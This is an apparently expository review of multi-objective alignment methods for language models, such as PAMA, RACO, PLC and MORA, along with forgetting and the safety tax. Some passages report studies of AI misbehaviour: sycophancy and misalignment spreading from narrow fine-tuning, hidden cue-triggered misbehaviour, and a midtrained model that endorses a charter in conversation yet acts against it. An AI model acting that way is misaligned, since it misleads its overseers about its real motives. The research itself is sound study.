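*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) argues that comparing full gradients takes too much computation for large models. With ten objectives and ten billion parameters, the comparison takes about 10¹² operations per step. The paper's method, PAMA, applies the shortest-average rule to the advantages, which are single numbers, and needs only about ten operations. The saving may matter less than these figures suggest, since Vári-Kakas and colleagues found that with four objectives the extra computation was negligible compared with calculating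 the gradients. Storing several full gradients still takes a lot of memory, however.

PAMA first replaces every negative advantage with zero. It then takes the weighted average closest to zero, which is the smallest of the resulting advantages. A response with advantages of 3 for helpfulness and 1 for brevity therefore gets 1, and a response that is below average on any objective gets 0.

This can stop training too early. Suppose a model gives three responses equally often, and their scores for helpfulness and safety are (5, 1), (1, 5) and (0, 0). The average is 2 on each objective, so the advantages are (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−2, −2). Every response is below average on at least one objective. If training applies the rule to each response separately, as the published pseudocode appears to do, there is no update. Yet making the third response less common and the other two equally more common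 would improve both objectives.

He and Maghsudi claim to prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-critical point, but their derivation leaves out the average over responses. They say this omission makes no difference, but in this example it makes training stop at a model that is not Pareto-critical.

In the experiments, PAMA did best on the smallest model. GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, learned to write long and positive film reviews. Averaged over the test set, its sentiment score was 2.32 with PAMA, 1.62 with a weighted sum and 1.47 with an approximation to MGDA, and PAMA also had the highest length score. He and Maghsudi repeated the GPT-2 training with eight random seeds but ran the larger models only once. On LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, the goals were harmlessness and length:

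| Method | Harmlessness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate MGDA | −0.28 | 9.08 |
| Weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |

Here PAMA was the most harmless but had the lowest length score, so it made a different trade-off and did not dominate the other methods. The approximate version of MGDA also kept the negative advantages that PAMA discards, so it is unclear how much of PAMA's gain on GPT-2 came from choosing the smallest advantage.

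### Keeping to the developer's weights

MGDA and GAPO reach one compromise, and the developer has no say in which. RACO, the method of Chen and colleagues, starts from CAGrad because CAGrad stays near an average, and replaces that average with a weighted one. The developer chooses weights w₁ and w₂, and the update is

g₀ + c ‖g₀‖ · (p₁g₁ + p₂g₂) / ‖p₁g₁ + p₂g₂‖

where g₀ is w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ and CAGrad's rule determines p₁ and p₂. Chen and colleagues found that CAGrad often gave most of the correction to the objective that the developer had weighted least. They therefore cap each p at the corresponding w. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and correction weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the cap changes the latter to 0.3 and 0.2. The objective with the low weight then makes up 40% of the correction's weights instead of 70%.

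The cap has no effect when the whole correction favours one objective. In the running example, p is (1, 0), and a developer who gave honesty a weight of 0.1 would cap p₁ at 0.1. The formula then rescales the correction to its full length, so the update is the same as it would be without the cap.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and compared RACO with two other methods that use DPO-style losses. One minimises a weighted sum of the losses, and the other, AMoPO, adapts its weights during training. They tried five weightings between 0.2 and 0.8 for each method.

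The main summarisation task used 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Human raters had chosen the better summary in each pair, and the shorter one counted as more concise. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved Llama on quality, but only RACO also improved it on conciseness. Across the weightings, RACO had the best trade-offs for both Qwen and Llama.

In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was also the longer one. For such a pair the two DPO gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so no update can help both objectives. The metric was the average of σ(log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)) on held-out pairs. When the objectives disagree about a pair, its two values add up to 1 whatever the model does. Any gain in the combined total must therefore come from pairs in which the shorter summary was also the better one. RACO's result is good evidence that it learned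 more from those pairs, but it doesn't show that RACO resolved the conflict in the others.

To test safety, Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to prioritize harmlessness when choosing between answers. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons against each of two baselines on each of four models. With equal weights, its win rates ranged from 47% to 71%, and three of the eight were below 50%. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 83 prompts, in which chance alone typically moves a win rate by five or six points.

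### Where these methods stop

The proofs for MGDA and RACO guarantee only a Pareto-critical point, and the model there may still be poor.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues give an example with two losses that share a perfect solution at (0, 1). The first is the squared distance from that point. The second is zero on a circle of radius 1 and rises steeply away from it. Once training reaches the circle, the gradient of the second loss is zero, so MGDA gives that loss all the weight and the update is zero. Every point on the circle is Pareto-critical, although training could move along the circle and reduce the squared distance to zero without raising the second loss. In their test, MGDA stalled on the circle, while an equal-weight sum came within 0.01 of the solution in 1,201 steps and MGDA-Decoupled did so in 265.

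There was no barrier in that example. The library example with two independent habits has one, and splitting its rating into two objectives shows what happens to a rule that protects both. As before, x is the probability of admitting ignorance and y the probability of suggesting how to find out. Let

usefulness = 0.5 − 0.4x + 0.6xy

clarity = 0.5 − 0.3y + 0.6xy

An admission alone gives the user nothing to act on, and a suggestion after a confident guess is confusing. The two scores add up to the original rating, 1 − 0.4x − 0.3y + 1.2xy.

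At the confident guess, x and y are both zero. The gradient is (−0.4, 0) for usefulness and (0, −0.3) for clarity. Probabilities cannot go below zero, so the only possible changes raise x, y or both. Raising x lowers usefulness and raising y lowers clarity. No available step improves both objectives, so the guess is Pareto-critical. Yet the model that always does both scores 0.7 for usefulness and 0.8 for clarity, while the guess scores 0.5 on each.

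Starting slightly away from the corner doesn't help. At (0.1, 0.1), MGDA's update is about (−0.09, −0.12), which makes both habits rarer. The update improves both usefulness and clarity, but it leads back to the guess.

A rule that never lets either objective fall cannot get from the guess to the combined answer. Every path between them passes through a point where the total is 0.9 or less, so at least one of the two scores there is 0.45 or below. A rising multiplier got past this barrier earlier because it let the rating fall for a while.

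RACO does allow an individual objective to fall, but it has a similar limit. Chen and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients and a small enough learning rate, any point to which the method converges is a critical point of the weighted loss, and therefore also Pareto-critical. Ordinary training on the weighted sum stops at critical points of the same loss. Their proof also implies that every step reduces the weighted loss by at least

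½ η (1 − c²) ‖g₀‖²

so RACO cannot climb over a barrier in the weighted loss either. At c = 0.8, this guaranteed reduction is only 36% of what the same argument gives for the plain weighted sum. The method may still take a better path, since this is only a lower bound.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, make the case for tolerating temporary losses. They argue that strict rules leave models at poor compromises when a better one lies beyond a valley in which one objective is worse. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), reduces the penalty for a response that is bad for one objective if it is good for the others. With two objectives, it multiplies a negative advantage by

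2σ(−S/τ)

where S is the other objective's advantage, if that is positive or zero, and τ is a temperature. Suppose a response has advantages of 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness. With equal weights and τ = 1, the method keeps only 24% of the penalty, and the combined advantage is 0.88 instead of 0.5.

On Llama-3.1-8B, an AI judge gave PLC average scores of 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, against 5.18 and 8.87 for GAPO. These are scores of finished models, so they don't show whether training crossed a valley. In the library example, the method would not help a model that starts at the confident guess. Relative to the guess, an admission alone has advantages of −0.4 for usefulness and 0 for clarity, so no gain in clarity offsets the loss and the full penalty remains. The rule also creates a safety risk, because the more helpful a harmful answer is, the less training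 penalises the harm.

### Is a weighted sum just as good?

Two studies from 2022 cast doubt on whether any of these rules beat a simpler method. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin and colleagues minimised the unweighted sum of the task losses. When they added standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques from single-task training, this method matched or beat the specialised ones on image tasks and simulated robot control. They suggested that the specialised methods may work largely as regularisers, which discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely.

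Xin and colleagues, in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tried many fixed weightings of the objectives on translation and image tasks. The specialised methods reached no trade-offs that a well-chosen weighted sum could not match. They also warn that a method can appear better than its baseline because the baseline's settings were poorly chosen.

Hu and colleagues replied in 2023 with *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. They analysed linear networks whose shared layer is too small to serve every task fully, and proved that some Pareto-optimal solutions can be unreachable whatever weights are chosen. This is the same problem as a dent in the Pareto front. Unlike training on a fixed weighted sum, MGDA can stop at a balanced model in a dent, because the two gradients there cancel for some weights. But it can also stop anywhere else on the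 front, depending on where it started. RACO offers no advantage here, because it always moves downhill on a weighted loss.

The objection and the reply are compatible. Kurin, Xin and their colleagues measured what happened in practical networks, while Hu and colleagues proved what can happen in small ones. Whether fine-tuning a language model resembles the small networks is an empirical question, and answering it requires a carefully tuned weighted sum as the baseline. The newer papers vary in how close they come to that:

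| Method | Weighted-sum baseline | Weights tried |
|---|---|---|
| GAPO | Sum of rewards, with PPO | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, for a variant of GAPO only |
| PAMA | Sum of rewards | Not stated |
| RACO | Sum of DPO losses | Five, from 0.2 to 0.8 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | Sum of DPO losses | Equal weights only |
| PLC | None among the listed baselines | None |

P-GAPO, the variant in the GAPO paper, lets the developer choose weights. It did better than the weighted sum of rewards at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. P-GAPO divides each gradient by its length and adds the results with the chosen weights. Because this is a weighted sum of rescaled gradients rather than MGDA's rule, it can harm an objective. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the running example's update is (−0.28, 0.64), which lowers honesty. The comparison is therefore evidence for rescaling gradients, but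 it doesn't test whether requiring joint improvement helps.

RACO's comparison is the fairest in its choice of weights, because every method got the same five. But Chen and colleagues also tuned the radius c for each model family, choosing values from 0.4 to 0.8, and the main text describes no similar search over the baselines' learning rates. When the two gradients point in the same direction, RACO's correction makes the step 1 + c times as long. Adam removes much of this constant factor, but with plain gradient steps it remains, and a weighted sum with a higher learning rate might close part of the gap.

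MGDA-Decoupled beats an equally weighted sum of its four objectives by about one point. Equal weights are a reasonable default, but they are only one untuned weighting, so this lead is weak evidence against weighted sums in general. Kurin and colleagues' result suggests that changing the regularisation alone could produce a difference of that size.

Even if a tuned weighted sum does equally well, tuning it takes a separate training run for each set of weights. MGDA and GAPO reach a compromise in one run, which is useful to a developer who has no strong view about the trade-off. RACO and P-GAPO take weights as an input, so exploring their trade-offs takes as many runs as it does with a weighted sum.

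## The order of training and the choice of data

Rules for combining gradients treat the starting model and the training data as fixed. Changing either can change the final model, even when the gradients are combined with an ordinary weighted sum.

### Starting beyond a barrier

In the library example with two independent habits, x is the probability of admitting ignorance and y the probability of suggesting how to find out. Their two slopes add up to

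1.2(x + y) − 0.7

so x + y rises only if it is already above 7/12, or about 58%. With plain gradient steps on x and y, starts above that line lead to the combined answer, and starts below it lead to the confident guess.

Demonstrations can move a model across the line. If a developer fine-tunes it on written examples of the combined answer, the loss is the negative logarithm of that answer's probability:

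−log(xy) = −log x − log y

The slope for x is −1/x whatever the value of y, so every step makes admissions more common. The same is true of suggestions. This loss doesn't include the ratings, so the dip in the ratings doesn't hold training back. From (0.1, 0.1), the demonstrations only need to raise both probabilities to 30%. The rating there is 0.898, lower than the original 0.942, but reward training from that point ends at 1.5.

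Pretraining text includes many replies in which someone admits not knowing the answer and names a person or archive that might have it, so a pretrained model may do both together even before further training.

For large models, this is still mostly an argument by analogy. In Tsilivis and colleagues' parity experiments, demonstrations made reinforcement learning succeed, but the obstacle there was a plateau. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* showed that early training can determine which region of the loss landscape an image classifier ends up in. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that otherwise matched copies of a language model lost different amounts of a behaviour learned from demonstrations, depending on the final part of pretraining.

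### What a second stage does to the first

Developers often train for one objective after another. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, both starting at 0. Its safety loss is ½(a + b − 2)² and its reasoning loss is ½(a − 3)². Both losses are zero at a = 3 and b = −1, so the objectives don't conflict.

| Training | a | b | Safety loss | Reasoning loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4.5 |
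| Safety only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Safety, then reasoning | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both together | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The second stage returns the safety loss to exactly its starting value. Training on the reasoning loss raises a but doesn't lower b to compensate, because the reasoning loss doesn't depend on b. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when later training undoes earlier learning in this way. It can look like a conflict between safety and reasoning, even though there is a model that does both perfectly.

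Replaying the old data helps. Another round of safety training followed by another of reasoning training cuts the final safety loss to 0.5, and each further pair of rounds cuts it to a quarter of its previous value. Penalizing drift in the parameters works less well. With an added loss of ½(a − 1)² + ½(b − 1)², the second stage stops at a = 2 and b = 1, where both losses are 0.5. Penalizing only changes in the model's behavior on safety prompts, which here depends on a + b, still allows training to reach the solution where both losses are zero.

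The KL penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning usually measures drift on the prompts of the current stage, so it does little to directly preserve behaviour on other prompts.

Joint training also did better in a direct comparison on a version of Llama 3. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, applied DPO to pairs they picked from 16, 32 or 64 sampled answers per prompt. They measured the share of harmless answers and the share of comparisons won on helpfulness, which were 46.7% and 50.0% before DPO:

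| Answers sampled | In sequence: harmless | In sequence: helpful | Together: harmless | Together: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.8% | 39.6% | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| 32 | 97.9% | 34.4% | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| 64 | 97.5% | 46.4% | 99.4% | 54.3% |

Training in sequence took helpfulness below its starting level, and training for both together raised it slightly. Harmlessness was nearly the same either way.

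OpenAI had met the problem years before. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, and reported that this training lowered its scores on some standard language tests. This is an alignment tax, a loss of capability caused by training for safety or other desired behaviour. Their remedy was a form of replay. They mixed gradients from ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement-learning updates, which amounts to maximising

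average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · average log-probability of pretraining text

where γ sets the weight on the old data. Lin and colleagues later found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that weight averaging did best among the remedies they tried, though a small loss remained.

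### The safety tax on reasoning models

The question came up again with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The survey defines a "safety tax" as a loss of general performance that safety fine-tuning inevitably causes. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it more usefully as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from before safety training to after, which can be zero.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured it on three reasoning models that other groups had built from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 harmful questions for five epochs, with one of two sets of answers. The answers in DirectRefusal have a short, fixed passage of thinking followed by a refusal. Those in SafeChain have long reasoning. Accuracy here is on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and harm is the share of 1,000 harmful prompts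 that drew a harmful answer:

| Stage | s1.1: accuracy | s1.1: harm | DeepSeek: accuracy | DeepSeek: harm | LIMO: accuracy | LIMO: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 40.4% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 58.6% | 60.4% | 55.6% | 50.7% | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 0.8% | 40.4% | 6.3% | 34.9% | 1.2% |
| Then SafeChain | 51.5% | 30.8% | 54.6% | 42.1% | 41.4% | 30.5% |

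Each training stage damaged what the previous one had achieved. Reasoning training made all three models more harmful. DirectRefusal then removed most of the harm, but it also removed all or nearly all of the gain in reasoning, or left the model worse at reasoning than before reasoning training. Huang, Hu and colleagues conclude that this trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable in this kind of sequential pipeline.

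The results don't show that safety and reasoning conflict in general. The second stage contained no reasoning problems, so nothing in its loss helped preserve reasoning ability. DirectRefusal also taught the models to think briefly as well as to refuse, and short thinking alone could lower scores on hard science questions. LIMO with SafeChain lost eight points of accuracy without becoming safer, so its loss of accuracy wasn't a trade-off for safety.

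DeepSeek lost only one point with SafeChain, whose answers came from a larger DeepSeek model. Huang, Hu and colleagues suggest that safety data close to a model's own writing style may do less damage, but they note that harm fell less in that case.

Later work tries to reduce the safety tax in several ways. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. *SAVeR²* first fine-tunes the model to reason about safety, then selects training prompts of moderate difficulty and applies reinforcement learning with several checkable rewards. Moderate difficulty suits GRPO because it needs groups of responses that include both successes and failures.

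*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models and finds that the three safest, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and one from Qwen, all reason before answering. This is further evidence that the requirements do not inevitably conflict. The paper also warns that post-training and distillation (training one model on another's answers) may systematically weaken safety, which is more consistent with forgetting than with a conflict between requirements.

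### Gaining a skill without losing alignment

Training a model on a harmless-looking skill can also change its behaviour far outside that skill. In *Selective Generalization*, a spring 2025 project, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues looked for ways to limit this with a small amount of alignment data.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on harmful medical advice. The aim was a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved well everywhere else, as a stand-in for behaviour that is useful in one setting and dangerous in others. Without protective data, the misbehaviour spread to unrelated questions. The protective data were about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

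In the second, they taught the small model Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, the user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at arithmetic but also became sycophantic, confirming users' false claims about capital cities and medicine even on questions it could answer correctly when asked directly. Here the protective data were corrections of users' mistakes about capital cities.

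They compared seven methods:

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | adds alignment data to the task data, sometimes with a higher weight | no protection against bad advice spreading at normal weight; at a high weight, protection at the cost of the task |
| KL penalty | penalises changes in the model's output probabilities on the alignment data | among the two best on medicine, promising on mathematics |
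| Representation constraint | penalises changes in the network's internal activity on the alignment data | promising on mathematics |
| Gradient projection | removes from the task gradient the part that lies along the alignment gradient | best position on mathematics |
| DPO | trains on aligned and misaligned answers in pairs, alongside the task | among the two best on medicine |
| Safe LoRA | projects the weight changes onto directions linked with alignment | poor |
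| O-LoRA | keeps the weight changes for the two aims at right angles | poor |

For methods with an adjustable strength, plotting task performance against alignment gave a trade-off curve. The better methods moved the curve outwards, but none removed the trade-off. The mathematics results varied widely across six repeats, so the ranking of the leading methods there is uncertain.

A commenter was surprised that the KL penalty beat mixing by so much. If the original model had written the example answers, the penalty should act much like adding more of the same examples. One possible reason for the gap is that the penalty compares whole probability distributions, whereas imitation uses only the token that appears in the text. If someone else wrote the examples, imitation also pulls the model away from its original answers.

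A toy experiment shows why a few examples protect so little. Azarbal and colleagues trained a model to name a colour when given a point and a trigger word, and it reached perfect accuracy. They then trained it to swap the colours for words of positive emotion. Accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero, far below guessing, which suggests that the model had learned to swap the colours everywhere. Adding one food word with its original colours to the training data restored accuracy on that word and little else. With five words from a category, accuracy began to recover in other categories too. Words for negative emotions were the hardest to protect, probably because they are closest in meaning to the words whose colours were swapped.

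Working out greatest common divisors does not require a model to agree that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The trade-off curves therefore come at least partly from what the training data leave unspecified, rather than from a true conflict between the requirements. A model can also score well on a curve and still have a problem. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding that mixing in benign data can seem to remove misbehaviour but leave it intact when the prompt contains particular cues.

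### When the examples create the conflict

Developers who train on preference pairs can choose which pairs to include. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its selection method, BALIGN, matched the alignment reached with the full dataset and preserved general knowledge, reasoning, coding and mathematics. Some of the alignment tax therefore came from examples that the model didn't need to reach that level of alignment.

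*Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping a preference pair only if the preferred answer is better on every objective. With DPO, this removes gradient conflict within each pair, because when the same answer is preferred for both helpfulness and safety, the two losses for that pair are identical, and so are their gradients.

Chen and colleagues tested RACO on Reddit data in which the better summary was also the longer one in 60% of pairs. Keeping only the pairs in which the better summary was also the shorter one would therefore leave about 37,000 of the 92,858 pairs. Quality and conciseness would not conflict in that training data, but users would still ask for summaries of posts that a short summary can't cover.

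The filter may remove an avoidable conflict, or it may only remove hard cases from the training data. Suppose someone asks how to poison a neighbour's noisy dog, and the two sampled answers are a working method and a flat refusal. The method wins on helpfulness and the refusal on safety, so the filter discards the pair. If another sample declines but explains how to deal with the barking, it beats garbled poisoning instructions on both objectives, and the filter keeps that pair. The conflict on this prompt came from which two answers were compared. Other requests may have no answer that is better on both objectives, and there the filter discards the comparison from which the model would have learned which objective comes first. The model's behaviour on such requests then depends on the starting model and on how training on easier requests generalises. A developer can check this behaviour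 by testing the finished model on prompts for which the filter kept no pairs.

Huang, Lin and colleagues place the limit in the prompts. When they sampled answers to plain safety prompts, more than 30% got the lowest of five helpfulness scores, and taking 64 samples instead of 16 didn't help. Their method, MORA (Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation), rewrites such prompts so that an answer can earn both rewards:

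1. Find prompts on which the model's average helpfulness is below a threshold.
2. Have a language model combine each with an ordinary request, in several versions.
3. Sample answers to every version, and keep versions for which some answers are safe and others are not.
4. For each version, subtract the helpfulness of the least helpful unsafe answer from that of the most helpful safe one, and choose the version with the largest difference.
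5. Train with DPO to prefer that safe answer to that unsafe one.

MORA might rewrite the request about the dog as a question from someone who has thought of poisoning the animal and wants to know how to get some sleep. Whenever the difference in step 4 is positive, the chosen answer is better on both objectives, so the pair also meets the Reward Consistency rule. MORA obtains such a pair by changing the question, whereas the filter would drop the question.

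They replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 of these examples. After training on helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness in sequence, the Llama model gave these results:

| Method | Harmless | Helpful | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.7% | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| OrthAlign, the strongest rival | 87.3% | 71.6% | 66.6% |
| MORA | 99.7% | 76.6% | 72.5% |

Training for both requirements together with MORA produced scores of 96.5% for harmlessness and 79.1% for helpfulness. The best scores among competing methods were 95.0% and 75.0%, respectively. In another test, adding up to 5,000 rewritten examples to a fixed set of safety data raised the helpfulness score to as much as 73%, while harmlessness stayed above 97%.

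These gains are large, but they don't establish that prompts cause the conflict. MORA's training set contained new answers sampled from the model itself, while the competing methods used existing ones, and the test with growing amounts of data changed both the amount and the kind of data. The main comparisons also leave out Reward Consistency. Harmlessness was scored on blunt harmful requests and helpfulness on ordinary ones, so a model could do well on both without ever giving an answer to a delicate question that is both helpful and careful.

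MORA also leaves out the hard comparison between a safe answer and a very useful unsafe one, because the rejected answer is always the least helpful of the unsafe ones. The high score on blunt harmful requests suggests that refusals still generalized to them.

### Pretraining on accounts of well-behaved AI

Data can also shape a model before preference training. The web contains many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive or seize power, and a model that learns to predict such text might behave the same way when told that it is an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

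One version had ordinary data and another had most text about AI removed. Two more had ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The test put the model in a scenario and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not in the other. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

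| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second column of results is more convincing because the researchers had written thousands of documents for each question in the first set. Training on good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, and filtered text would rarely contain such descriptions.

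The effect survived fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well as adding them throughout (15.2% against 13.2% after later training). But after the same later training, the model trained with bad examples was less misaligned than the ordinary one, so the effects of base training didn't simply carry over.

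Average scores on seven capability tests fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the drop may be due to chance. They did not test reinforcement learning, and their models chose between two written options instead of acting. The good examples did not prevent broad misbehaviour after later training on narrowly harmful data.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that small changes in later data can undo such a start. They used midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, to teach models about a fictional trading world in which a dispatcher chooses one of five ships, guided by either profit or a charter of seven rules. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later led to different choices, the model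 midtrained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model midtrained on profit chose the cheapest ship 92% of the time. Because the fine-tuning data were identical, this difference came from midtraining.

Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive cut those figures to 13% and 46%. So few examples can have this effect because a model can predict every answer in the other 98% correctly with either motive. Those examples therefore do little to favour one, and the 164 supply nearly all of the gradient that distinguishes between the two, however many documents came before.

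Charter midtraining also only partly taught the rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. When Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of the seven rules, midtraining raised adherence to the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. In a third model, charter midtraining raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 when followed by GRPO without written reasoning. When that model reasoned in writing, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the options, and sometimes quoted the charter, but then chose the cheapest ship anyway.

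The model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time endorsed it about equally in ordinary conversation, so a developer could not have told them apart by asking which motive they preferred.

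## What training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together has achieved

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published by Anthropic in 2022, is an early, detailed study of how helpfulness and harmlessness interact in training. It describes preference models (Anthropic's term for reward models) of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Anthropic varied the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, keeping the total at about 42,000 comparisons.

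Models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other kind, usually picking the wrong one of two responses. The two datasets evidently rewarded opposite features, such as full answers in one and refusals in the other.

Training on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data still worked. The researchers suggest that a mixed model in effect classifies each request and then applies the matching preference. Larger models did this better. Raising the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. Much of the tension between the two goals therefore came from the limits of small models.

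### Inside small reward models

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked for the same tension inside the network. They trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's data, using two families of language model (SmolLM2 and GPT-2), three sizes of each and three random seeds. They trained a third of the models only on helpfulness data, a third only on harmlessness data, and the rest on both.

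The mixed models often did worse than the single-aim models. These are average accuracies on four of the tests:

| Test | Better response | Harmless only | Helpful only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | refusal | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests | refusal | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| XSTest, should refuse | refusal | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, should respond | answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

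XSTest measures whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that look alarming. Averaged over its two halves, the single-aim models scored 52% and 51%, close to chance, because one nearly always preferred the refusal and the other the answer. The mixed models averaged 75%. A model that always favours refusals scores well on a test where refusing is always right, so part of the apparent disadvantage of mixed training comes from the choice of test. The 41.6% on dangerous requests is still a real failure, because a good mixed model would get those right too.

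The same problem affects a measure that Tanwar and Atanasova call behavioural retention. It takes the cases that at least one single-aim model judges correctly and measures the share that the mixed model also judges correctly. Retention averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks. But if one single-aim model always favoured refusals and another always favoured answers, at least one of them would be right about every case in XSTest, even though neither could tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Retention would then equal the mixed model's accuracy, so a low value doesn't mean that mixed training destroyed a skill.

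They next identified the neurons behind each aim by taking the 10% most active on the matching data. Setting these to zero in the harmless-only models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Doing the same in the helpful-only models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. They concluded that the neurons promote one aim and often suppress the other.

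Damage to the models could by itself explain part of this pattern. A model that guesses between two responses is right 50% of the time, so damage that leaves a model guessing raises its accuracy wherever it was below 50%. Without the selected neurons, the harmless-only models' accuracy fell from 99% to 71% on the first half of XSTest and rose from 6% to 33% on the second. Both changes are towards 50%, and the models' scores also moved closer to zero, as they would in a less decisive model.

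Tanwar and Atanasova found that about half of the neurons linked with helpfulness or harmlessness were linked with both, compared with 30% expected by chance. Removing these shared neurons from the mixed models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while removing neurons linked with only one aim lowered scores by about a point at most. They then copied activity from each single-aim model into the shared neurons of the mixed one, and scored each task +1 if the two sources changed the result in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average was −0.5 on harmlessness tasks, against +0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was only −0.04.

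Helpfulness and harmlessness therefore seem to compete for the same neurons when a small reward model scores refusals. The experiment can't show whether a better arrangement is possible in a network of that size but training failed to find it. Anthropic's results suggest that the competition would ease in larger models, which this study did not include.

### Three aims, measured separately

Honesty adds a third source of interference. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, compare their method, AlignX, with an earlier one called H³Fusion. Both start from LLaMA-2-7B. For each aim, a copy of the model gets its own fine-tuning:

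| Version | Helpfulness win rate | Unsafe answers | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| H³Fusion, base model | 13.8% | 42.0% | 18.8% |
| H³Fusion, tuned for helpfulness | 66.5% | 46.0% | 26.9% |
| H³Fusion, tuned for harmlessness | 59.9% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| H³Fusion, tuned for honesty | 6.8% | 3.2% | 41.1% |
| AlignX, tuned for honesty | 80.8% | 6.2% | 61.5% |
| AlignX, all three combined | 91.2% | 29.4% | 91.1% |

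The model in the fourth row rarely gave an unsafe answer but was less helpful than before tuning. Most of that loss, which looks like a sign of severe conflict, was avoidable: AlignX's honesty-tuned copy, in the fifth row, was almost as safe, far more helpful and more honest. Kashyap and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting for part of the interference. To limit it, they fine-tune each copy with a system prompt that states the aim, then record its internal activity and how its weights changed.

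A second stage recombines the three aims. For each request, a router sets the weight of each of three expert sub-networks, and a correction then adjusts those weights according to how the experts' internal activity clusters. The model is thus explicitly built to apply different standards to different requests, which Anthropic's researchers thought large preference models might do by themselves. The combined model did very well on helpfulness and honesty, but 29% of its answers were unsafe, nearly five times the share for the honesty-tuned copy.

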